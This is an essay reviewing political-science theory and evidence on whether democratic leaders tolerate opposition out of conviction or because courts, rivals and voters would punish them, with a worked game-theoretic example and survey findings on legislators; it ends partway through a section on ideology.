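# Do Democratic Leaders Tolerate Opposition from Conviction or Because Checks Make Them?

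## The question and the terms it needs

Democracy requires leaders to tolerate people who want to remove them from power. Presidents and prime ministers command police forces, tax offices and prosecutors, yet many let their rivals found parties, attack the government in print and take over if they win an election. Political scientists disagree about why. Some mainly credit leaders' beliefs, while others emphasize the consequences leaders would face if they suppressed the opposition.

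In December 2015, the party of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro lost the legislative election by a landslide, and Maduro accepted the result. His concession alone doesn't reveal his motive. A president who thought his opponents had a right to win would have conceded, but so would one who thought them traitors and expected the army, street protests or foreign governments to make annulling the vote a disaster. Levitsky and Ziblatt recall in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that the opposition's victory seemed to refute critics who held that Venezuela was no longer democratic. Less than two years later, a new single-party assembly took over the legislature's powers. Conviction was never the more likely explanation for the concession, since the government had already imprisoned a major opposition leader in 2014.

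Most cases are less clear. Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, announced in 2015 that he would not run again in 2017, just as his party was abolishing the term limits that barred him from running. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) lists the reasons: mass protests, defeats in local elections, changed economic incentives, and his wish to "not go down in history" as a man who clung to power. Bermeo does not say how much each reason mattered, and Correa himself may not have known.

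### Conviction and enforcement

Pluralism means accepting that opponents may organise, criticise the government and win power. Dahl starts from much the same idea in *Polyarchy*, a classic study of how democracies form. He considers whether a government's opponents can "openly and legally organize" into parties and compete in free and fair elections.

A leader's pluralism is internalized if the leader would keep it up even if nobody could punish intolerance. It is enforced if it lasts only while intolerance would hurt the leader or probably fail. Both definitions depend on how a leader would act without checks. A well-checked leader never faces that situation, so observers can learn little from such a leader's good behaviour. Real people presumably fall somewhere in between. A prime minister might never consider jailing a journalist but still redraw constituency boundaries as soon as the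 courts allow it. It is therefore often more useful to ask how much temptation a leader's conviction would withstand than whether the conviction exists.

In *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, Ingham (2025) grants that some officials are committed to democracy on principle, but supposes that at least some, "and perhaps most", obey its rules for conditional and instrumental reasons. He treats this as a premise of his theory and does not measure it.

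*Norms of Democracy, Staged Democrats, and Supply of Exclusionary Ideology* (Valentim 2024) offers a narrower term. A staged democrat professes support for democratic norms only to avoid the social penalties for saying otherwise. Valentim coined the term for ordinary citizens and studied them in Switzerland, where frequent referendums let him compare what people told survey interviewers with how the country then voted in secret. The gap was three times as large when a far-right party had endorsed the position in question. Valentim counts disapproval of far-right parties as one of the "norms of democracy", though he concedes that support for such a party need not be anti-democratic. Some of the professed support disappears in the voting booth, where there is no social penalty. This method is harder to apply to leaders, because they govern in public and have more to fear than embarrassment.

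The people and institutions that can punish a leader impose two kinds of checks. Horizontal checks come from other elites and institutions, such as courts, legislatures, parties and the press. Vertical checks come from citizens, through elections and protest. Neither kind works automatically. Roberts, Bunce and colleagues point out in *Global Challenges to Democracy* that a court or an electoral commission restrains a president only when its members choose to use its powers, and that a disciplined party can put its own people on several such bodies at once. The question of conviction or constraint therefore also applies to the people who enforce the checks. A president may obey the law purely out of fear of the judges, while the judges act out of conviction or out of fear of somebody else.

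### How leaders remove checks

Democratic backsliding is the removal of constraints that hold an elected executive to account. Scholars disagree about which cases count. Bermeo includes any state-led weakening of the institutions that sustain a democracy, including military coups. Waldner and Lust (2018), in *Unwelcome Change*, count a case only if at least two of competition, participation and accountability decline, because otherwise every dispute over district boundaries might qualify.

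An elected leader can weaken checks on power quickly or slowly. In a self-coup, a sitting leader moves suddenly and illegally against other institutions to keep or extend power, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Executive aggrandizement, Bermeo's term, is the gradual weakening of checks by the executive, usually through legal means such as referendums, statutes or decrees. The leader can claim a popular mandate for each step. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a 2010 referendum on two dozen constitutional changes, which gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law then gave the justice minister more control over the bodies that appoint and discipline judges. Within six months, more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

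Bermeo wrote about aggrandizement because she thought her colleagues were neglecting it. They had published a great deal on why democracies break down but much less on how, and they mostly studied clear collapses, which were becoming rarer. She counted five self-coups in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Blatant fraud on election day had also declined. Aggrandizement was becoming more common, and opponents found it hard to fight. Few people march over the membership of an electoral commission. When judges and journalists protest, the government can dismiss them as special interests, often with a majority behind it. Drawing on sixteen cases, Haggard and Kaufman also argue in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021) that small successive abuses divide and disorient the opposition. Sudden attacks on democracy still happen. Roberts and colleagues, for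 example, class Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the November 2020 election result as an attempted self-coup.

Bermeo reads the change of method as a rational response to incentives. Foreign donors began to cut aid after coups, and election monitors made crude fraud riskier, so ambitious politicians moved to techniques that outsiders find harder to condemn. If similar incentives explain the fall in self-coups, then much of that fall reflects deterrence, and leaders may be no more tolerant at heart than they were in 1990. The evidence doesn't settle this. Even on election-day fraud, Bermeo notes an open debate over whether changed norms, monitors or independent vote counts caused the decline.

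Checks that deter some leaders may frighten others into dismantling them. Each of Correa's three elected predecessors had lost office early, amid hostile media, street protests and the decisions of legislators and judges. Correa had reason to see the checks on him as weapons, and Bermeo calls his attack on them a predictable reaction.

### Two unwritten norms

Leaders can hurt their opponents in many ways without breaking the law. Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that for much of the twentieth century, two norms kept American politicians from using most of them. Mutual toleration means that competing parties accept one another as legitimate rivals. Forbearance means not using a legal power to its limit against opponents. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ziblatt gave pardons and impeachment as examples. A president may pardon whomever he likes. The House of Representatives can impeach a president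 by simple majority, but for most of American history the opposing party has not done so every time it controlled the House.

Ziblatt told Fitch that a norm is an unwritten rule "sustained by punishing or rewarding certain behaviors", so we can't treat both norms simply as matters of conviction. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2021), in *Democracy by Deterrence*, explain forbearance without relying on conviction. In their account, each party refrains from tilting the electoral rules because the other could retaliate once in power. This restraint lasts while the law leaves both parties about equally able to hurt each other. It breaks down when one party's voters are easier to target legally, as when city dwellers lose influence to gerrymandering (the drawing of district lines for partisan advantage) or poorer people find it harder to vote under identification laws. That party's threat to retaliate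 is then no longer credible, so the other party has less reason to hold back. Helmke and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out other mechanisms.

Ziblatt also suggested to Fitch that Southern Democrats and Northern Republicans had little to fear from each other from the 1870s to the 1960s because they kept racial equality largely off the agenda. Such tolerance needs little conviction or enforcement, since the politicians could lose an election without losing much else. The stakes were low for them because Black Americans were excluded, and Black Americans suffered for it.

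Ingham objects to Levitsky and Ziblatt's definition of forbearance as avoiding acts that respect the letter of the law but violate its spirit. If every US senator agreed to abolish the filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, that would arguably violate the spirit of a chamber designed to slow majorities down, but it would not endanger democracy. Ingham would define forbearance as avoiding actions that are legitimate but that not all citizens recognise as legitimate. Such actions split the public and leave people on each side doubting that the others would join them against a real abuse. If he is right, a leader who holds back also helps preserve enforcement by citizens.

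### Where tolerance might come from

*Why Politicians Are More Tolerant* (Sullivan, Walsh, Shamir and colleagues, 1993) found that national legislators in Britain, Israel, New Zealand and the United States were more tolerant than their publics. One explanation is selection, meaning that people whose personality, background and beliefs already incline them to tolerance are more likely to reach office. The political scientist Dankwart Rustow proposed something similar in 1970. He described a "double process of Darwinian selectivity" in which voters choose among parties, parties choose among would-be leaders, and convinced democrats do well in both contests. Roberts and colleagues, who quote Rustow's phrase, add that the same process could instead favour the intolerant.

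Sullivan and colleagues also tested whether legislators learn tolerance in office, where they meet people with opposed ideologies, have to bargain with them, and know that their own views may become law. Selection had an effect in all four countries but could not account for the whole gap in at least three of them, so the researchers gave much of the credit to political experience. They lacked data following the same people over time, which would have been a better test.

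It is also unclear what politicians learn from holding office. In *Elitism versus Populism*, Bram (2025) summarises the argument as one about reciprocity, in which politicians learn that an unfair tactic they use today may later be used against them. A politician who has learned this has mostly learned about punishment, so their tolerance is still enforced, even if they now anticipate the retaliation.

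Punishment can also make parties tolerate opposition without teaching them to value it. In Adam Przeworski's theory, which Roberts and colleagues contrast with Rustow's, rival parties obey the rules because each expects to compete again and would lose more by breaking them than by following them. They need not like the rules or each other.

A fourth possibility is that power changes people. Bram reports a common belief among populists that serving in government corrupts politicians, but he does not test it. If it is true, a leader who had sincerely internalized pluralism by election night may lose that commitment within ten years.

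### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different outcomes when a check weakens. If selection explains tolerance, the leader was tolerant before taking office and stays so. If leaders learn to value opposition while in office, veterans should be more tolerant than newcomers, and their tolerance should also last. If leaders tolerate opposition because they fear punishment, their tolerance should drop as soon as they notice that the threat has gone. If power corrupts, tolerance should decline with time in office even where every check remains.

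So it helps to watch what leaders do when a term limit is removed or their allies take control of the legislature. Roberts and colleagues observe that a shift in the balance of power can show what a democratic bargain rested on. If a leader turns on opponents soon after a check disappears, fear of that check was probably a large part of the earlier restraint. Continued tolerance is harder to interpret, because the leader may be sincere or may still fear some unmeasured check, such as the risk of prosecution after leaving office. Checks also seldom weaken by accident. Often the leader weakened them, and leaders who do that are hardly representative of leaders in general.

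The alternative is to make politicians choose when being tolerant means giving something up. Such choices occasionally arise in ordinary politics. In 2016 the Republican senator Lindsey Graham opposed filling a Supreme Court seat in an election year and invited people to use his words against him if he ever changed his mind. In 2020 he backed Donald Trump's nominee less than a month before the election. Joe Biden had argued against election-year appointments in 1992, supported Barack Obama's in 2016 and denounced Trump's in 2020. Both men cited principle, and it was possible to show otherwise only because the situation repeated itself almost exactly. Bram, who recounts this example, creates such repetitions deliberately by giving politicians essentially the same choice and randomly varying which party gains from it. An ordinary survey question about whether majorities should respect minorities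 is a much weaker test, since respondents give up nothing by answering yes. But Bram's subjects are state legislators and local officials making choices on a questionnaire, and their position is very different from that of a president who commands an army.

Advanced AI raises the stakes of this question because it could replace many of the people who enforce a leader's orders. A leader who wants to jail opponents or defy a court needs police officers, prosecutors, clerks and perhaps soldiers to go along, and any of them can refuse, leak or stall. Ingham's account of deterrence assumes that some group of people can see an abuse and resist it together. AI-enabled power is the added capacity to act, watch or persuade that a leader gains when AI does work that once needed many people. A leader with enough of it might need far fewer people's consent, and would have less to fear from those who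 refused. Internalized pluralism would survive that change, but enforced pluralism would survive only if somebody had built other checks in time.

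## Models of when a leader obeys the rules

Formal theorists of democracy mostly leave conviction out. They assume leaders care only about office, policy or money, and ask when such leaders would still hold elections and accept defeat. Democracy is self-enforcing if everyone with the power to wreck it does better by complying with its rules. Fearon (2006) argues in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that it has to be self-enforcing, because no outside party can hold a national government to a contract to hold elections.

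Fearon concedes that leaders who had internalized the rules might solve the problem by themselves. But he writes that liberal theorists since Locke have not counted on finding such leaders, because power tempts people too strongly and fierce competition could convince almost any faction that it was right to keep the other side out. Even a leader who sincerely believes in fair elections can believe more strongly that the opposition would ruin the country.

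### Compliance without conviction

Weingast (1997) argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that democracy is stable only if officials have an interest in respecting its limits. He treated policing those limits as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, as Fearon describes it, two social groups agree to rebel together if the ruler violates the rights of either. Such an agreement is hard to keep because a ruler can attack one group and spare the other, which must then take risks on the first group's behalf.

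Fearon gives a simple mathematical version of Przeworski's theory that parties obey the rules because each expects to compete again. In it, two parties, the rich and the poor, can each accept elections or try to seize power permanently by force, and fighting destroys part of the prize. A party prefers elections if its chance of winning them is at least its chance of winning a fight multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive.

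Suppose the rich control the army and would win a fight nine times in ten, but fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize. The rich then accept democracy only if they expect to win at least 72 per cent of elections. The poor accept it as long as the rich win no more than 92 per cent. If fighting destroyed half the prize, the acceptable range would widen to between 45 and 95 per cent. Each party tolerates the other as long as its chances in elections roughly match its chances in a fight. A party that expects to lose most elections but could easily win a coup has no reason to be tolerant.

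Fearon objects that this theory doesn't explain why anyone would hold elections. A coin toss would divide power just as well, and the parties could weight the coin to match their military strength. He argues instead that elections help citizens threaten their ruler. In his model, a ruler divides a fixed sum each period between the citizens and himself. Each citizen loses something by protesting, and the ruler falls only if enough of them protest. If each citizen sees only his own share, and small protests go unnoticed, the model has no equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only his own) where the ruler gives the citizens anything.

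Elections change that in two ways. Everybody knows when the next one is due, so if the ruler cancels it, they all find out at the same time. The results also pool what citizens separately know about how the ruler has treated them. In the published version of the paper, Fearon (2011) attributes this shared signal to known electoral rules as well as the calendar.

The signal works when a ruler suspends an election or blatantly rigs it, but packing an electoral commission gives citizens no such signal. This fits Bermeo's observation that ambitious leaders have moved from crude fraud to subtler methods.

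### The incumbent and the restrainer

When the public gets no clear signal, resistance has to come from people closer to the leader. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) fits ten recent models into one framework whose players are an incumbent, a restrainer and the voters. The restrainer can be a court, an opposition party or some other part of the elite.

The incumbent first decides how much subversion to attempt, if any. He might try to extend his term, rewrite the electoral law or curb the media. The restrainer then decides whether to oppose him. If she doesn't, the attempt always succeeds. Opposing him lowers her payoff by *c*, and the attempt then fails with probability *q*, which measures her strength. A successful attempt widens the range of policies the incumbent can impose, raises his chance of keeping office after the voters have turned against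 him, or both. He then proposes a policy, and the voters decide whether to support him.

In this framework, the incumbent faces no direct penalty for a failed attempt to break the rules and has no personal aversion to trying. An extension that adds both the penalty and the aversion, using invented numbers, shows how conviction and enforcement interact. The extension does not come from Grillo and colleagues.

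Suppose the leader gains 10 if an attempt succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, perhaps because failure leads to prosecution. Let *v* be his inner aversion to trying, measured in the same units. A leader whose pluralism is purely enforced has a *v* of zero. The restrainer loses 15 if the attempt succeeds and loses 3 by opposing it. Her opposition makes the attempt fail with probability *q*, which saves her 15*q* on average, so she opposes it only if *q* exceeds 0.2. A leader who expects opposition would gain 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 10 − 30*q*, on average by trying, and he holds back if *v* is at least that large.

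| Chance that opposition succeeds (*q*) | Does the restrainer oppose? | Leader's expected payoff before aversion | Smallest *v* that prevents an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Yes | −5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.21 | Yes | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.15 | No | 10 | 10 |

At *q* = 0.5, or any *q* above one third, even a leader with no scruples complies. A would-be dictator and a devoted democrat then behave the same way, so an observer cannot infer *v* from compliance. When checks are weaker, an observer can learn a little about *v* from compliance. A leader who complies at *q* = 0.25 must have a *v* of at least 2.5, but it could be much higher.

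Checks can also fail abruptly. A leader with a *v* of 6 complies while the restrainer's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.21, and his behavior gives no warning. At 0.19, the court or party that restrained him is almost as strong as it was at 0.21, but its members no longer find it worth opposing him. His expected payoff from an attempt jumps from 3.7 to 10, so he makes the attempt.

A leader can produce the same collapse without changing a court's formal powers. If threats to judges' careers raise the penalty for opposing him from 3 to 8, judges with an even chance of stopping him will give up, because opposing him prevents an average loss of only 7.5.

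Some leaders may refuse to break the rules for any gain, but the example implies that a large enough gain would persuade anyone. It also assumes that everyone knows *q*. Real leaders have to guess it, and one who overestimates a court's power may obey the rules for years out of mistaken fear.

Restrainers may have their own reasons not to stop a leader. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Howell, Shepsle and Wolton in which the restrainer lets a leader take new powers because she might want him to use them in a future emergency. Blocking his next request doesn't take back the powers he already has, so he can ask for more. In another model, by Hollyer, Klašnja and Titiunik, the restrainer is the leader's own party. Its members can punish him for manipulating elections, but if he is charismatic, they may lose the next election if they remove him.

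Researchers have tested theories of elite restraint much less than theories about voters. Of the 37 empirical papers that Grillo and colleagues classify, 10 deal with elite restraint, and 8 of those use observational data because experiments on elites are difficult to run. Researchers can use the framework to work out what would follow from a given balance of power, but not to measure *q* or *v* in any actual country.

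### Ambitions that voters cannot see

Voters can also remove a leader, but they may not know his aims. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models this uncertainty. Grillo and colleagues, working from an earlier version, explain that the incumbent is one of two types. An ideologue wants drastic policy change and needs looser constraints to achieve it. A closet autocrat wants the same policy but also wants power for its own sake. Voters know how common each type is but not which one they have elected.

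The incumbent, who may be a closet autocrat or a sincere ideologue, proposes an institutional reform, and voters decide whether to keep him after seeing how far it goes. They tolerate a bigger reform if they think closet autocrats are rare, or if they want large policy changes themselves. In one equilibrium both types propose the most extensive reform that voters will accept, so voters cannot tell from the reform which type he is. A closet autocrat then wins another term before voters learn what he is. He resembles Valentim's staged democrat, though he fears losing office rather than the disapproval that Valentim's citizens fear. Voters can protect themselves by accepting only modest reforms, but then they lose policies they wanted from a sincere ideologue.

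Chiopris and colleagues conclude that citizens who fundamentally oppose authoritarianism can still cause backsliding by supporting an incumbent. Milan Svolik, by contrast, models voters who see an incumbent's manipulation and accept it to get the policies they want.

The court reforms in Poland could fit either account. Nalepa (2020), in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding*, notes that the Constitutional Tribunal had struck down laws to vet judges for past collaboration with the communist authorities. When the Law and Justice party came to power in 2015, its leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, began replacing liberal judges on the Tribunal with sympathisers and presented this as unfinished decommunisation. He could have been an ideologue who meant it or a closet autocrat who used it as a pretext. Nalepa argues that the party's voters cared about the rule of law and sincerely believed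 in the reform. However, her survey data also show the polarised elites that Svolik's theory requires. A later survey experiment in Poland by Chiopris and colleagues supported their model, but it is evidence about how voters reason, not about Kaczyński's motives.

A leader who backs down may also be seeking support rather than showing restraint. In another model that Grillo and colleagues review, Grillo and Prato suppose that voters judge a leader against what they feared he would do. If he weakens a constraint and then adopts a milder policy than they expected, they can be so relieved that they support him more than if he had left the constraint alone. Stronger democratic values among such voters can encourage this manoeuvre, because the voters are more afraid at first and then more relieved.

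Journalists, courts and investigators could tell voters which type of leader they have, if voters trust them. *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (Steimer 2026) describes Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo's model of what happens when that trust is in doubt. Responsible critics respond to suspicion by waiting for stronger evidence, so they speak less often. A larger share of the criticism voters hear then comes from people who want to harm the leader, and voters have more reason to dismiss all of it. A leader who has nothing to fear from criticism stops avoiding acts that look like power grabs.

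### Retaliation and popularity

Opposition parties that expect to govern soon can deter a leader even if the public doesn't trust them. Helmke and colleagues use this idea to explain forbearance, and Grillo and colleagues describe how it works. Two parties start with an equal chance of holding office in each period. The party in power can tilt the rules, within legal limits, to raise its chance of staying there. Both parties follow what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy: they leave the rules alone until one party tilts them, and from then on both do so at every opportunity.

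The strategy requires the parties to have roughly equal legal means and the law to leave little room for tilting. If there is more room, the immediate gain is too tempting. Helmke and colleagues compiled data on American states to document how Republicans and Democrats came to differ in their legal opportunities and then in their strategies. They apply the model only where parties stay broadly within an established constitution, so it can't explain why a leader refrains from a self-coup.

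Neither party in this model has any aversion to tilting. A party that refrained from tilting even though its rival could not retaliate would therefore have a *v* above zero. Its restraint would be better evidence of conviction than decades of good behaviour between well-matched rivals.

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask how a leader's popularity affects the temptation to make himself harder to remove. Voters in the model value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader, since a better candidate may come along later. At the start, the incumbent stays in office only if voters want him. In each period he can take a step that makes him harder for them to remove, and the advantages add up.

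Backsliding can begin when an incumbent is either very popular or very unpopular. Voters who find the incumbent very appealing see little use in being able to replace him, so they knowingly let him entrench himself. An incumbent whom voters will oppose whatever he does can stay in office only by subverting democracy, so he tries to. A December 2021 version of the paper calls these routes "populism" and "polarization". Democracy is safe when voters find the leader's opponents neither very attractive nor very unattractive. Even then, voters must let a more appealing incumbent have some security in office. A leader who can hope to win fairly, and who would lose his voters by cheating, has a selfish reason to obey the rules.

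Miller's model, which Grillo and colleagues also cover, leads to a similar conclusion for different reasons. An incumbent with little chance of re-election has nothing to lose from a power grab. If he is nearly certain to win, his opponents have nothing to lose from falsely accusing him of one, and he responds by attempting it more often. Close elections discourage both power grabs and false accusations. In these models, a leader can therefore stop tolerating opposition after a landslide or a slump in the polls, even if his values and the constitution stay the same.

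### Do rules for knaves make knaves?

In these models, a leader's values are fixed, and the question is what the checks must do. Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, argues that checks can change those values. Laws written as if people are likely to cheat risk destroying the goodwill of citizens and politicians towards the state, and people who have lost it may behave as badly as the lawmakers expected.

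Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, use psychology to explain how this might happen. When people feel controlled, the outside pressure replaces their own motive, since they no longer need both. A rule that implies their good intentions count for nothing also damages their self-esteem and makes them less willing to act well unprompted. A rule they experience as supportive can have the opposite effect. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, reviewed laboratory and other studies and found compelling evidence that outside intervention can weaken motivation in some conditions and strengthen it in others.

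The political evidence is thinner. Frey and colleagues compared tax evasion across the 26 Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average, or about 1,600 francs less per taxpayer. In the cantons that relied most on elected representatives, it was 4 points above the average. Neither the frequency of audits nor the size of fines had a statistically significant effect. The study links honesty to political participation among taxpayers, but cantons with more referendums may differ in other ways the researchers could not measure, and the study doesn't show that courts and legislatures make presidents less principled.

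In a 2002 reissue of the paper, Frey recommends popular referendums and initiatives to maintain civic virtue. This remedy also complicates his case. Citizens may see these votes as a sign of trust, but for politicians they are another check, because they can strike down laws.

The worked example shows why crowding out would still matter. A leader with a *v* of 3 complies at *q* = 0.25. Suppose a stronger court raises *q* to 0.5, and years of supervision lower his *v* to 1. He still complies, so nobody notices the loss. If *q* later falls back to 0.25, he makes an attempt he would once have refused to make. Checks might instead build conviction, if politicians learn tolerance by having to bargain with opponents. The Swiss data can't show which effect is larger in leaders.

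David Hume answered the objection long before Frey raised it. In a passage that Frey and colleagues quote, he advised anyone designing a constitution that "every man ought to be supposed a knave". John Stuart Mill, whom they also quote, wanted constitutions to assume that rulers will abuse power, "not because it always is so", but because power tends that way and free institutions exist to guard against it. Both recommendations make sense even if crooked politicians are rare, because an unchecked one can do so much damage.

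James Madison applied similar reasoning in Federalist No. 51, one of the essays written in 1787 and 1788 to persuade Americans to ratify their constitution. He wrote that people need government because they are not angels, and that those who govern must also face limits. He wanted the members of each branch to have the means and a personal motive to resist the others. In the worked example, *q* represents the means, and the 15 that the restrainer stands to lose is the motive. Madison's scheme requires little virtue from anyone, but it depends on judges and legislators losing something when the leader wins, and those who owe him their careers may lose nothing.

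Frey agrees that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, so he and Hume differ mainly over how much distrust does more good than harm. In the worked example, a country that weakened its court from 0.5 to 0.15 to show confidence in its politicians would need that confidence to raise *v* to at least 10 in every leader who might win office, which is a demanding condition.

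## Surveys and experiments on politicians

Researchers have questioned politicians to try to measure something like *v*, the inner aversion to breaking the rules in the worked example above. A questionnaire removes most of the penalties for intolerance, since no court or rival party will act on an answer about an imaginary government. It also removes the rewards, since a politician who turns down an unfair advantage in a hypothetical question doesn't lose an election as a result.

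### Are politicians more democratic than the public?

Democratic elitism is the theory that politically active people are more committed to democratic rights than ordinary citizens are and protect democracy from the public's intolerance. McClosky (1964), in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, supplied its best-known evidence. He surveyed people who had attended the national party conventions and a sample of the general public, and found much stronger support for democratic norms among the convention-goers. According to the lecture slides *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes*, both groups overwhelmingly endorsed the abstract principles, but far fewer people supported specific applications of them.

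*A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (1966) described the theory as "fast becoming part of the conventional wisdom of political science" and questioned it both as an ideal and as a guide to research. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, disputed McClosky's survey on theoretical and empirical grounds. But other researchers, including Sullivan and colleagues, kept finding the gap between elites and the public. A 2007 review by Peffley and Rohrschneider, which Bram quotes, concluded that where the two differ, elites are clearly more democratic.

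But the averages hid large differences within each group. The political scientist Paul Sniderman and his colleagues reanalysed McClosky's data in 1991 and found that conservative members of the elite supported democratic norms less than liberal members of the public did. Nearly everyone endorses rights in the abstract, so Sniderman argued that the theory holds only if politicians keep backing those rights in specific controversies where citizens abandon them.

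In 2024 Bram put three questions from McClosky's later work to American local officials and members of the public. One was whether a majority has a duty to respect the minority's rights or should be able to do whatever it wants. Most people in both groups chose the minority's rights, and officials did so more often. But respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and a respondent may picture the other party as the majority, in which case they are defending their own side's rights. Politicians also know better than most people which answer sounds respectable, so their answers to such questions are especially hard to trust.

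Votes in real legislatures aren't much more revealing about motives. In 2013, 73 Republicans in North Carolina voted for a voter ID law and 41 Democrats voted against it. The Republicans may have wanted to keep Democrats from voting or worried about fraud, and the Democrats may have been defending the right to vote or their own seats. One Republican precinct chairman said openly that the law would hurt the Democrats, and later resigned, but his remark doesn't show why the 73 legislators voted for it. Bram also cites an experiment in which Republicans still supported such laws after learning that the laws might raise minority turnout, which is hard to explain if their only motive was to suppress votes.

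### What legislators believe about the other side

*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 534 state legislators in the summer of 2022. The legislators' support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election that their own party had lost, averaged 11.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. A nationally representative sample of the public had averaged 26.4 on the same questions. The legislators also disliked the other party less than the public did and were less willing to justify violence by their own party.

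This question is a harder test than McClosky's because refusing to accept a lost election would help the respondent's own side. Politicians still lose nothing by giving the respectable answer, though, and some of the 15-point gap may arise because they are better at recognizing which answer that is.

Druckman and colleagues also ran an experiment. Before legislators gave their own views, the researchers randomly assigned them to guess how an average voter from either their own party or the other party would answer. They then told some legislators the true figure. Legislators put the other party's voters at 48.1, nearly twice the public's real score, and their own party's voters at 19.4, which was too low.

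Legislators who learned the truth about the other party's voters became less supportive of undemocratic practices. Their support averaged 7.8 on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.3 among those who had guessed and heard no correction. The difference is small on that scale, but it is almost a third of the uncorrected group's support. Their dislike of the other party also fell, from 64.4 to 59.6, but this change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their support for violence did not fall significantly.

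Some of the legislators' intolerance therefore seems to be defensive. In the retaliation model of Helmke and colleagues, a party that believes its rival has abandoned the rules gains nothing from holding back, so it starts tilting them in its own favor. Two parties that both prefer mutual restraint could therefore abandon it because of a false belief. However, the legislators learned only about the other party's voters, not about the politicians they would have to trust. They also answered in the same survey that gave them this information, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

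### The same rule with a different winner

The Democratic representative Pramila Jayapal had long wanted to abolish the Senate filibuster, but she stopped calling for this after Republicans won the presidency, the House and the Senate in 2024. She acknowledged that she would have championed abolition if Democrats had won all three. Politicians rarely admit that their view of a rule depends on who benefits, so Bram designed an experiment to test whether it does without asking them.

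He described a proposal by the majority in another state or local government. Half the time, at random, he told respondents that the majority was their own party. Otherwise he left the party unnamed, so respondents had to judge the rule without knowing who would gain. The difference in support between the two versions measures how much partisan advantage matters.

State legislators considered a proposal to move the drawing of voting districts from a bipartisan committee of legislators to a committee appointed entirely by the governor. They also considered a proposal to approve judges in groups, which would make it harder for the minority to object to any one of them. Local officials considered a proposal to replace district elections with elections across the whole area, which would help the ruling party keep its seats. They also considered a proposal to enlarge the governing board and let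 its top official fill the new seats until the next election.

Bram scored answers from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support, with 0.5 as neutral. State legislators averaged 0.34 when they didn't know which party would gain, and 0.46 when they knew their own party would. The public moved from 0.44 to 0.56. Local officials moved the most, by about 0.17. Bram also asked respondents how much support they expected such rules to get from each party.

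| Respondents | Rise in support when own party gains | Support expected from own side | Support expected from opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local officials | About 17 points | 60% | 70% |
| State legislators | About 12 points | Just over half | About 70% |
| General public | About 11 points | 62% | 64% |

Bram concludes that politicians overestimate how willing both their opponents and their own colleagues are to restrict the minority. An overestimate is plausible and fits what Druckman and colleagues found about voters, but its size is uncertain because respondents estimated the share of people who would support a rule, while Bram measured the average strength of support. An average of 0.46 could mean that nearly everyone in a chamber is lukewarm or that the chamber is split between strong supporters and opponents.

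He found no significant difference between Democratic and Republican politicians in how strongly they responded to their own party's advantage, though the state legislators' figures leave some room for doubt. With the party unnamed, Republicans were about 11 points more supportive than Democrats. When their own party stood to gain, Democrats moved by about 16 points and Republicans by about 6 or 7. In a sample of this size, the difference between those shifts could be due to chance.

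The shift could also have a motive other than partisan advantage. A Democrat may sincerely think that Democrats draw fairer districts than Republicans do. Bram points out that a legislator in Massachusetts, where Democrats far outnumber Republicans, could see an evenly split committee as unfair to the majority. Such a legislator would be biased but not cynical, and her opponents would still have reason to worry, because she would trust her own party with powers that she would deny to theirs.

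### Why the two surveys do not conflict

Druckman and colleagues compared how much politicians and the public support undemocratic practices, while Bram was mainly interested in how much that support changes when a respondent's own party gains. The first study seems to support democratic elitism and the second seems to refute it, but their findings can both be true, because a group's support can start low and still rise a lot when its party gains.

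Bram's state legislators were about 10 points less supportive than the public, whether or not they knew who would gain. But legislators whose party would benefit were about as supportive (0.46) as members of the public who didn't know who would benefit (0.44). The comparison is rough, because Bram recruited the public from an online panel of volunteers and showed them the local scenarios as well as the state ones.

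The acts also differed in how flagrant they were. Few legislators would endorse refusing to accept a lost election, but changing who appoints a districting committee is usually legal, and a politician can find a decent argument for it. So politicians may be fairly firmly opposed to open attacks on elections but much less opposed to tilting the rules. If that pattern extends to national leaders, their scruples are weakest against executive aggrandizement, which is also the method citizens find hardest to resist.

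Few politicians answered these surveys. Druckman and colleagues had a response rate of 7.8 per cent. In Bram's studies, 5.4 per cent of the state legislators he emailed responded, and 3.7 per cent of the local officials invited to the first survey completed it. New Hampshire, which has an unusually large legislature, supplied 62 of his 308 state respondents, and California supplied none because its legislators' email addresses aren't public. Random assignment protects the comparison between the two versions of a proposal among those who answered, but it doesn't show how those who didn't would have reacted. Politicians who ignore surveys could be more or less tolerant than those who fill them in.

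### Ideology, competition and fear

Local officials with strong ideologies, about a quarter of Bram's first sample, were the most sensitive to who would gain. When the party was unnamed, they were less inclined than moderates to support the unfair rules. When their own party would benefit, their support rose by about 15 points more than the moderates' did. This was true of both very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans.

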